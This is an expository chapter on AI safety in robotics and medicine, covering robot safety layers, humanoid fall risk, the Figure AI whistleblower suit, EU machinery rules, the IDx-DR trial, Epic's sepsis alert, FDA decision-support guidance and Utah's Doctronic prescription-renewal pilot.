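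A change by the maker, integrator or employer can undermine the others' work. Suppose the employer in the separation example starts giving the robot heavier boxes, so that it takes 0.5 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. The person walks 0.32 m further before it stops, and the robot travels another 0.10 m. The safe distance becomes 2.28 m, but the scanner still lets the robot run at full speed until she is 1.86 m away. This can happen even if the maker stated the correct stopping time for each load and the integrator did the calculation correctly for the original boxes. An employer who changes the task takes over part of the integrator's job, and has to repeat the assessment or pay someone to do it.

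The worker in Goseong was employed by an installer and working at another company's plant, so his safety depended on at least two companies. If each assumes the other has locked off the power, it may stay on. The companies need to agree before the visit which of them will lock it off.

### Learned controllers and the safety layer

An integrator who programs an arm to stack boxes knows its path in advance. She can check the path for places where the arm could trap a hand and slow the arm there. A learned controller instead generates new movements from its camera images, so it may reach for the same box from the left one time and from above the next.

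Testing every movement is impossible. An arm with seven joints, each with ten possible positions, has ten million possible poses. Checking one per second would take 116 days, even without varying the speed, the load or the position of a person nearby.

*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys other reasons why learned robots are hard to predict. A camera can show a cup's shape but not reliably its weight or how slippery it is. People and objects keep moving while the controller computes a movement, so the movement may be out of date before it begins. A skill that works with one cup or gripper may fail with another. If the gripper closes without securing the cup, the cause could be an old position estimate, a bad choice of grip or a late movement, and engineers need records from several parts of the system to find out which.

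Developers usually leave the learned controller uncertified and put a much simpler system between it and the motors. This safety layer has its own sensors and does not model the task. Many times a second, it checks a few quantities, such as the robot's speed, its distance from the nearest person and the force in its joints. If any of these is outside its limit, the layer overrides the controller and stops the robot. The developer then has to certify only the layer, because the claim that the robot keeps its distance no longer depends on the controller's commands.

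The layer must allow for the worst command the controller could give. In the separation example, the robot moved at 1 m/s, but a faulty controller might accelerate it at 10 m/s² during the 0.1 seconds in which the layer reacts. It would be moving at 2 m/s when it started to brake, and would need 0.6 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. The minimum distance would rise from 1.86 m to 2.84 m. A developer who wants people to work closer to the robot has to cap the motors' acceleration with a limit the learned controller can't override.

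Even a perfect safety layer protects only against the dangers it measures. A robot may stay within every limit on speed and force while it puts a bottle of solvent beside a heater, hands a colleague a cup of boiling water, or gently leaves a heavy box on the edge of a shelf above someone's head. For these dangers, the developer has to restrict the robot's tasks and the objects within its reach, or show separately that it handles them safely. Someone could also manipulate a robot through its instructions, and *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other attacks.

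If the safety layer stops the robot whenever anyone walks past, the employer will be tempted to loosen its limits or switch it off. Gao and colleagues point out a similar tension over human help, since fewer interventions make a robot cheaper to run, but withholding help it needs can make it less safe. A developer should therefore count unnecessary stops during trials, because they are an early sign that customers will try to bypass the protection.

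### A robot that falls when its power is cut

Cutting the power makes most robot arms safe because brakes lock the joints and the base is bolted to the floor. A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. If the safety layer cuts their power, the robot falls, and locking its joints mid-step would not prevent the fall.

Suppose a humanoid 1.7 m tall falls over like a tree. If its weight is spread evenly along its height, its head will hit the floor at

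√(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s.

That is about eleven times the closing speed allowed in the earlier example for a 10 kg arm and a person's chest. A worker standing 1.5 m away might be out of reach of the robot's arms but still be hit if it fell. The separation distance would therefore have to include the robot's height, which makes it difficult for anyone to work beside it.

A humanoid could instead crouch, kneel or lower itself onto its hands before switching off, but its motors, sensors and balance control would have to keep working while it did so, perhaps for several seconds. If the balance control is learned, the safety layer depends on the kind of software it was supposed to make safe. The developer would then have to certify a simpler balance controller for emergencies and show that it can take over from any position the learned one might leave the robot in.

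Legs may not be worth this trouble in many factories. In a guide to humanoid safety, Fraunhofer IPA (2025), a German research institute for automation, defines a humanoid as a robot with a human-like upper body and two arms that can do a wide variety of jobs designed for people. It may move on legs or by another suitable means. A humanoid on a wide, heavy wheeled base can stop without falling over, and it can do much of the same work on a flat factory floor. Because this safer design is feasible, a company should not choose legs for such a floor just because they look impressive.

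Existing standards only partly cover either kind. ISO 10218 excludes the hazards of a robot moving around on a mobile platform, and it doesn't apply where the public has access. Fraunhofer IPA's guide therefore also draws on standards for service robots and driverless trucks, among others. In 2025 ISO was drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright on legs or wheels. ISO standards commonly take about three years to write, so companies are likely to release humanoids before this one is finished.

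heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* describes a more basic gap, reporting that humanoids lacked even emergency stops and that no guidelines existed for preventing them from colliding with people. In a separate study of humanoids, collaborative arms fixed in one place and similar arms on mobile bases, Fraunhofer IPA (2025) found that safety was the leading concern about putting such robots to use.

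### The safety engineer at Figure AI

Until a standard exists, the judgement of a company's own safety engineers matters more than usual. Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which builds humanoids for factories and eventually homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that he sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He says Figure fired him for warning that its robots were dangerous.

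According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, Gruendel alleges that when he arrived, Figure had no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risk. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. Futurism reports his claim that his weekly safety meetings with Adcock gradually became quarterly. He also says the company showed investors a safety plan and weakened it after they decided to invest.

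Gruendel says that in July 2025 he measured how hard the company's F.02 robot could hit. He calculated that the force was twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull. He told Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury, received no answer, and then urged Edelberg to move staff away from the robots. He also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator beside an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. He alleges that Figure abandoned most of his work on an emergency stop and removed a safety feature because someone disliked its appearance.

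The company dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a "change in direction", according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of his complaint. Figure has since said that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. He is seeking damages and a jury trial (Thubron, *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*). News coverage reports no ruling, and his allegations remain unproven.

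Many ordinary factory robots can fracture a skull, which is why they work behind fences. Gruendel's measurements, even if correct, therefore don't establish that Figure did anything wrong. That depends mainly on whether people stood within the F.02's reach while it could move at full strength. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as he describes, suggests that at least one person did.

He says the company gave him a raise of $10,000 a year the day after the impact test and praised his work, less than two months before firing him. If so, the claim of poor performance is harder to believe but could still be true, since managers sometimes praise an employee whom others want to remove. To examine the two explanations for his dismissal, a court can compare his reviews, the messages and the timing, which outsiders can't do.

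California law makes it somewhat easier for Gruendel to prove retaliation. It protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. If an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer rebuts it. Gruendel says that Figure dismissed him days after his most detailed warnings. The presumption is sensible because the employer knows why it fired someone and holds most of the records.

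### What a company owes to an internal warning

Whatever the court decides about Figure, developers have good reason to take such warnings seriously, because their engineers see malfunctions and near misses long before regulators do.

Checking safety warnings can be worthwhile even if most turn out to be exaggerated. Suppose a check costs $20,000, one warning in ten is right, and ignoring a correct one leads to an expected loss of $1 million. The expected loss from ignoring any one warning is then $100,000, five times the cost of checking it. By Hand's formula, a company that routinely ignored such warnings from its safety engineers would be negligent, even though nine in ten were wrong.

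The potential harm also grows with the number of robots. Thubron reports that Figure expects to have more than 200,000 robots in factories and homes by 2029. If each worked 2,000 hours a year and made a dangerous, violent movement once in 100,000 hours, there would be 4,000 such incidents a year across the fleet. In a laboratory with ten of these robots, there would be about one every five years, so the company could dismiss it as a freak event.

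This does not mean that a safety engineer should be able to veto a product. She may overestimate a danger or ask for a precaution that costs far more than it is worth. Managers may disagree with her, but they should give a written reason and have someone with no stake in the release date review it. While they decide, they should keep people away from the robot. Marking off an area around a prototype costs almost nothing and can be undone in an afternoon if the warning proves mistaken.

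A written warning makes it hard for the company to claim later that it couldn't have foreseen an accident, which gives managers a perverse incentive to discourage written warnings or avoid setting up a reporting system. Courts can remove that incentive by treating the lack of a system as evidence of negligence in itself, as Yao proposes for missing logs. Otherwise, a company that records its near misses would face more legal risk than one that keeps no records.

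Protecting employees from retaliation isn't enough to make the robots safe. If Gruendel wins, he may receive money, but the verdict would not require Figure to add an emergency stop. Employees also need a regulator that can inspect the workplace when their managers won't listen. People outside the company depend on such a regulator even more, because a family that buys a humanoid can't know what the company's safety engineers said about it.

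### Europe's checks on self-learning safety functions

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves, but the regulation will require them to involve an independent body, known as a notified body, before sale if a safety function relies on machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The notified body can, for example, examine the design or approve and monitor the manufacturer's quality system.

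The requirement applies to a learned controller only if it is the part of the machine that keeps people safe. If a robot arm learns how to pick up parts but a conventional safety layer stops it near people, the manufacturer may not need a notified body for this reason. The manufacturer probably does need one if the robot stops only when a neural network detects a person. This gives companies a reason to use the conventional layer wherever it works, which is good because that layer is easier to check.

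The regulation also bars self-evolving control systems from making a machine act beyond its defined task and space, and requires that people be able to correct the machine at any time. The manufacturer must make it possible to record data on the software's safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. These records would help an investigator establish whether a sensor had mistaken a person for a box. The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements.

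The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer could argue that the term excludes a network that stops learning before sale, even though nobody can list what the network will do. That reading would exempt many of the systems that most need a check. It matters more to the person beside the robot whether anyone can predict the network's mistakes than whether it is still learning.

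The regulation treats a function as a safety function if it serves to reduce a risk and its failure could increase that risk. A humanoid's learned balance controller plausibly qualifies, because the robot may fall on someone if the controller fails, but a manufacturer could reply that the controller is there only to make the robot walk. Notified bodies should reject that reply for any humanoid that works near people, since the robot can't stop safely without balancing.

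The robot standards are only partly ready for the change. On 7 September 2026, the European Commission listed both parts of ISO 10218 under the old directive, IBF Solutions reports. A manufacturer that follows them can now presume that its robot meets the directive's requirements on the points they cover. But the directive will apply for only a few more months, and the standards exclude mobile platforms, so a company can't rely on them to show that a walking robot is safe.

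## Two clinical systems, one tested before release and one after

A safety layer can stop a factory robot from hitting someone even if its learned controller makes a mistake. A diagnostic system has no such protection, because no simple sensor can detect whether a patient is healthy. To find out how often the system is wrong, someone has to run it on patients and compare its answers with a more reliable diagnosis. The maker of IDx-DR, which looks for eye disease in people with diabetes, did this before the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it sell the system. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a sepsis alert that spread to hundreds of hospitals before it was independently tested.

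### A trial in ten ordinary clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. More than 24,000 Americans lose some of their vision to it each year. Early treatment helps, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. With IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a clinic's own staff photograph the retina and the software interprets the images within seconds, without a doctor having to look at them. The result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a retest in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

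*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten American primary care clinics on people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who ran the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these images without knowing the system's answers.

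Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. With advice from the FDA, the researchers decided in advance that the trial had to show sensitivity above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and that they would aim for 85% and 82.5%. Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had complete results. The system detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After adjustments planned in advance, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The confidence interval for sensitivity is 82% to 91%, so the trial is good evidence that sensitivity exceeds 75% but does not establish that it exceeds 85%.

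IDx paid for the trial, and the paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations. But an outside firm locked the software before the trial began and kept the company from accessing the results until the end. Another 40 people had no completed expert grading, but even if the system had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would still have been 80.7%.

An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the stricter comparison, since the experts' photographs covered more than twice as much of the retina as the clinic staff's and were of better quality. The laboratory figure implied that the system would miss 3 in 100 people with the disease, but it missed about 13.

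### What the error rates mean for 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease.

| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Told to see a specialist | 87 | 84 |
| Told to come back in a year | 13 | 816 |

The system is right about roughly nine people in ten, but only about half of the patients it refers have the disease. Healthy patients are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces almost as many referrals as the disease does. The trial deliberately recruited some high-risk patients, and about 24% of its participants had the disease. At that rate, three quarters of referrals would be correct.

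A patient who is wrongly referred has an unnecessary eye examination, and the specialist will notice the mistake before treating her, whereas a patient whose disease is missed goes home reassured. Most of the missed cases were milder, however. The system detected 37 of the 38 participants whose disease threatened their sight, according to the experts' photographs.

Without the system, more cases would often be missed. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. If only half of the 100 ill patients see an ophthalmologist, and she detects 73% of them, she will find about 37, while the system would find 87. The system's advantage shrinks if people who skip eye examinations also ignore referrals. The system also tests for only one disease, and it did not flag six participants with an enlarged optic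 cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. A patient who stops her yearly visits to an ophthalmologist because the system cleared her could be worse off.

### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer of IDx-DR, not the clinician, assumes contractual liability for the system, and calls this arrangement innovative but exceptional. The arrangement makes commercial sense, because a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal photograph would be reluctant to buy a system that made her liable for its mistakes.

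There is also a moral reason to hold the developer liable. If responsibility should follow control, it belongs with the developer, which chose the training data and the balance between missed cases and false referrals, while the doctor has no realistic chance to correct the result. Liability also gives the developer a reason to improve the system. Suppose one missed patient in 100 loses sight that earlier treatment would have saved, and the damages are $500,000. With 13 misses per 1,000 tests, a developer that paid for all such losses would pay an average of $65 per test. Raising sensitivity from 87% to 90% would save it $15 per test, so it would make that improvement if it cost less. It would have much less reason to improve the system if doctors or patients bore the losses.

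The principle doesn't settle which patients the company should compensate. Every diagnostic test misses some cases, and a miss within the published error rate isn't necessarily anyone's fault. If compensation depends on negligence, most of the 13 missed patients may have no claim, no matter who has promised to accept liability.

Tying liability to autonomy can also backfire. A developer could avoid liability by having a doctor approve every result, even if the doctor lacked the time or information to disagree. Tesla put its customers in a similar position when it made them responsible for supervising Autopilot. It would be fairer to base liability on whether the clinician could realistically have caught the error, whatever the developer calls the system.

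### An alert that spread before outsiders had tested it

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in American hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff if the score exceeds a threshold. A doctor still chooses the treatment, but the alert affects which patients she examines first and how seriously she takes an ambiguous fever.

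Hospitals treat different patients and keep different records, so a model that works in one may fail in another. External validation checks for this by testing a clinical system on patients from places that were not involved in building it. Researchers at the University of Michigan published such a study of Epic's sepsis model in 2021, three years after its release. Other teams followed, including Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, who tested the model at two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). Wong, Currey and colleagues, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), summarise several of these studies as showing that the model was poor at predicting which patients would develop sepsis and that its scores did not match patients' actual risk.

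Researchers usually measure how well a model distinguishes patients by the area under a curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests of the original model, so the model may have done no better than guessing in at least one hospital.

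Wong and colleagues suggest that the results were poor partly because the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based partly on her order may be correct but give her no new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed some of these criticisms. Hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. Epic reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. By August 2025, organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but nobody had published an external validation across several health systems.

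### How well the new version works

Wong and colleagues published a comparison of Epic's new and original versions in February 2026, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which broadly supports Epic's figures. The original ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, doing worse at every site and every threshold. Epic says more than 100 organisations still use the original. A hospital that keeps it now needs a good reason, because a better version exists and the evidence is public.

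To compare the sites, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases before the patient met the clinical criteria. The table converts their results into approximate numbers per 1,000 patients.

| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
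| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

The thresholds show why each hospital has to do its own testing. If Michigan copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have fewer false alarms but miss more than 40% of its cases, and it would not know this without testing.

Even these figures overstate the model's performance. It can't produce a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis patients at Michigan. If we include them, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases in advance.

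The analysis also counts a case as caught if any earlier score exceeded the threshold, and patients at Michigan typically had 93 scores during a stay. But a nurse has to decide what the latest score means. When Wong and colleagues judged every score separately, by whether sepsis developed in the next 12 hours, the AUC at Michigan fell from 0.82 to 0.75. By this measure, a hospital would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one, depending on the site. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make them more accurate.

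Finally, the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to do both, which can make the alert look correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals switched versions, which is somewhat reassuring, but the old version also sent alerts, so the comparison doesn't show what the rate would have been without them. The study also wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts save lives.

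### Trusting an alert too much or too little

People tend to rely too much on suggestions from automated systems, which researchers call automation bias. A doctor might give antibiotics to a patient who doesn't need them because of a false alarm, or overlook a patient with sepsis because no alarm sounded. The second mistake is especially dangerous with a model that misses 40% of cases. Staff who rely on the alert to find sepsis may look less carefully for it themselves.

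False alarms can also make staff trust a system too little. At Michigan's threshold, the model flags about 185 patients in every 1,000, of whom 25 develop sepsis. If checking each one takes ten minutes, staff spend about 75 minutes for each case caught. That time would be well spent if the alert came hours before anyone suspected sepsis. For the cases it caught at Michigan, it typically came seven hours before doctors ordered a relevant test or antibiotics, but at Emory the lead was only 1.4 hours. Staff who see six false alarms for every correct one may also start to dismiss them all, whereas the operator in Uber's test car grew inattentive because her car rarely needed help.

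A developer therefore can't show that an alert is safe by measuring only its accuracy. The developer also has to observe what doctors and nurses do when the alert is right, when it is wrong and when it doesn't appear.

### Evidence, fairness and consent

Clinical ethics requires evidence before a treatment becomes routine. A hospital could gather that evidence for an alert at little risk by running the model silently and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. Michigan alone had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about three percentage points. A robotaxi company may need hundreds of millions of miles to learn its death rate, so delay is a much weaker excuse for skipping such a test in a hospital. Silent testing is easiest before staff depend on the alert. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but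 the hospitals already relied on the model for care.

Developers also have to update their evidence when the product changes. For a 2022 version of IDx-DR, the company reused data from the original trial, according to Innolitics (2022), which publishes copies of FDA records. Reusing data is quick, but a developer that repeatedly tests on the same patients may end up with software that works better on them than on other people. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the company ran at eight clinics when it switched to a handheld camera that takes only one picture per eye.

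Patients also have a claim to know whether a system works for people like them. The IDx-DR trial found no significant difference in accuracy by sex, race or ethnicity. But only 12 of the 819 participants were Asian, and at the average rate only about three of them would have had the disease, too few to estimate the system's sensitivity for Asian patients. Black participants made up 28% of those with complete results and 47% of those without. The researchers found no significant overall difference by race between these two groups, but a direct comparison of Black participants with everyone else suggests the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Some results were missing because the experts' grading was incomplete, so the gap doesn't show that the system failed more often on Black patients, but it is a reason to check whether it did.

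Wong and colleagues found no major differences between groups beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each. However, their definition of sepsis counts only patients whom doctors treated. If doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group, those cases will be missing from the audit.

Participants in the IDx-DR trial gave written consent. Ethics boards waived consent for the sepsis study because the researchers only analysed existing records. The waiver is reasonable for research, but it doesn't settle what patients should know about software used in their care. A clinic with IDx-DR can easily tell a patient that no doctor will read her images, that the test covers one disease and misses about one case in eight, and that she can see a specialist instead. Asking every feverish patient to consent to a sepsis model would be impractical, so hospitals owe these patients a substitute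 for consent, such as regular checks of the model's performance by someone who can switch it off.

### Which software the FDA regulates

A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guide that the agency revised in January, explains the four conditions. To be exempt, software must meet all of them:

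- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing her judgement.
- It lets her review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR fails the first condition because it reads images. The FDA also counts sepsis-alert software as a device, because the software gives a specific diagnosis and supports decisions too urgent for a doctor to review its reasoning. That description fits Epic's model, though the guide doesn't name it. The exemption also doesn't cover an agent that acts without a professional, such as one that renews prescriptions by itself.

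Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 version thought it imposed conditions that were not in the law and held back innovation. The FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment.

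Under the revision, the FDA won't enforce its rules against software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, it won't enforce them against a program that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests, but it will regulate one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours. The policy's weakness is that the doctor is often still trying to determine whether only one option is appropriate. If the software wrongly rules out a second diagnosis, she may overlook it because she no longer sees a list of options.

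FDA has no separate category for generative systems. At its March 2026 public briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an official said that software using a large language model may be exempt if it lets professionals review the basis for its recommendations. A model that suggests asthma drugs and links to the guideline could qualify. A model that interprets X-rays is a device, as is a chatbot that recommends treatment to patients, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules against some low-risk software.

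Language models make the condition about independent review harder to apply, because they can write convincing reasons for a wrong answer. A doctor can open a linked guideline, but she may not notice that the model ignored an allergy recorded years earlier. Suppose a model gives bad advice about 50 patients in 1,000. If doctors catch 80% of these errors, 10 patients receive the wrong treatment, but that rises to 40 if doctors are busy and catch only 20%. The same official said the agency had no specific recommendations for testing whether professionals can review a system's advice properly. A developer could test this before release by planting errors in test cases and counting how many the doctors catch.

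## An AI agent that renews prescriptions in Utah

A doctor has a chance to catch the mistakes of software that only advises her. Doctronic, an American start-up, has built an agent that decides whether a patient should stay on a drug and can itself send the renewal to a pharmacy. Utah announced a pilot of the agent on 6 January 2026, after agreeing not to enforce laws that would have forbidden it. Doctors still check every renewal, but the state and the company plan to withdraw that check in stages. Whether the plan is responsible depends largely on how much they can learn about the agent's mistakes at each stage.

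### From identity check to pharmacy

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for companies that want to test AI. Its contract with Doctronic sets out the agent's steps. The office published the contract as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), but despite the word "Draft", it was signed in October 2025.

A patient opens an account, and an outside firm verifies her identity. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the patient's name matches hers. It then looks up her latest prescription in Surescripts, a national database. If that prescription is newer than the one she photographed and has a different dose or schedule, a doctor takes over.

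Next, the agent asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks about her other medicines, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests she should have had. It then compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers her to a doctor. It must refer her if her case falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the drug may be causing complications. She can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor.

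The agent can't start a new drug or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician. It could originally renew 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but no controlled substances or injections. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate. The remaining 190 include blood thinners such as apixaban. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, while a patient who is wrongly refused one may run out and have a fatal stroke.

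### What the state agreed not to enforce

The contract runs for 12 months and suspends three sets of rules. The state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the agent authorises a renewal. It will not enforce certain telehealth rules, including one requiring Doctronic to give patients their medical records. It also will not discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals that rely on the agent, if they have no direct contact with the patient.

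All other laws still apply, and an injured patient can still sue. Each month, Doctronic must report how many renewals the agent accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints or harm it knows of. The Office can end the contract at any time for any reason.

A medical licence lets the state test a person's competence before she practises and discipline her afterwards. Utah waived the test for the agent and relies on supervision instead, but discipline is harder to replace. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor named on each renewal is accountable for it. But once the agent works alone, that doctor may never have looked at the case, and the division has promised not to discipline her for letting her name be used. If responsibility should fall on whoever controls the agent, it belongs mainly with Doctronic.

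Patients therefore need to know that the company can pay. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Doctronic had malpractice insurance holding the agent to the same standard as a physician. The signed contract contains no insurance clause, although the Office now says its agreements require companies to carry such insurance or insure themselves. Self-insurance offers patients little protection if a start-up runs out of money.

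Doctronic's terms of service also denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 per renewal, a patient who renewed two drugs every month would pay $48 in six months, so her cap would be $200. In May 2026 the Office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. *Healthcare AI*, the Office's later presentation to Utah's medical licensing board, lists changes to the terms among the improvements to the pilot.

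### Withdrawing the doctors in stages

The contract divides the pilot into three stages.

| Stage | What doctors review | Original length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients |
| 2 | Every renewal, after the agent has issued it | Next 1,000 patients |
| 3 | A monthly sample of 5% to 10% | All later patients |

The state has since tightened the first stage. Doctors must now review 250 renewals in each group of drugs, and the Office must give its approval, before the agent can renew prescriptions in that group by itself.

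Staged release limits how many people the agent can harm while its developer knows least about it. In the first stage, a doctor can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug. The doctor's task is also easier to do well than the operator's task in Uber's test car, because the doctor must decide every case instead of watching for a rare emergency. But if nearly all the renewals are fine, the doctor could still start approving them without much thought.

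Suppose doctors review 250 independent renewals and find no serious error. By the rule of three, the state can be 95% confident that the agent's true rate of serious errors is below 3/250, or 1.2%.

The first stage is therefore good at detecting an agent that often makes serious mistakes. If 2% of its renewals were dangerous, doctors reviewing 250 of them would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one dangerous renewal. But if only one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, they would have a 78% chance of seeing none. At that rate, an agent issuing 100,000 renewals a year would make 100 dangerous ones. At 1.2%, the highest rate still plausible after the reviews, it would make 1,200.

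Doctors would have to review 30,000 renewals without finding a serious error to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. The second stage brings the original total to only 1,250, which gives a limit of 0.24%. The third stage adds many more reviews but covers few of the patients at risk. If ten of 100,000 renewals a year were dangerous, a 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time, and a 5% sample about 60% of the time. Doctors would also find any error only after the pharmacy had received the prescription.

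Even the 1.2% limit is optimistic, because it assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 2.4%. The state also now counts prescriptions, whereas the signed contract counted patients. Doctronic says many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If 125 patients account for 250 renewals, those renewals provide less evidence than 250 independent cases would, because an agent that misunderstands one patient's kidney disease may make the same mistake with both her drugs.

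Reviewing each group separately is an improvement, because 250 renewals of cholesterol pills provide little evidence of how well the agent handles blood thinners. But drugs within a group also differ. The contract's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as apixaban and ticagrelor. If only ten of the 250 reviews in that class were for ticagrelor, ten good results would show only that the error rate for that drug was below about 26%.

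More reviews alone can't practically rule out rare, severe harm. The state can also remove the most dangerous drugs from the list, or program fixed rules that refer patients to a doctor if they mention a warning sign. Doctronic could also test the agent on thousands of invented patients, each with a hidden danger such as internal bleeding, and count how many it refers. This test would put nobody at risk, but real patients may describe their symptoms less clearly than invented ones.

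### The first five months

The state published its first results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review the agent's recommendation thought the renewal was appropriate in 91% of cases. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one doctor approved the renewal in 97% of cases. The table converts these rates into numbers per 1,000 requests.

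| Agent's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is biased upward because only disputed cases received a second opinion. A second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved. The 91% figure is the fairer measure of agreement with a single doctor. For newer pilots in which an agent may start a treatment, the Office requires at least 95% agreement before doctors stop checking in advance. Doctronic would pass that test with 97% and fail with 91%. Its own contract lists agreement as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

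The second doctors sided with the agent in about two thirds of the disputed cases. The state found this somewhat reassuring and told the licensing board that doctors agreed with the agent as often as with one another. But if the first doctors' doubts had been arbitrary, the second doctors should have approved about 91% of the disputed cases, the same share that the first doctors approved overall. The lower figure suggests that some of the doubts were about real problems, although a request for more information doesn't mean that the renewal would have hurt anyone.

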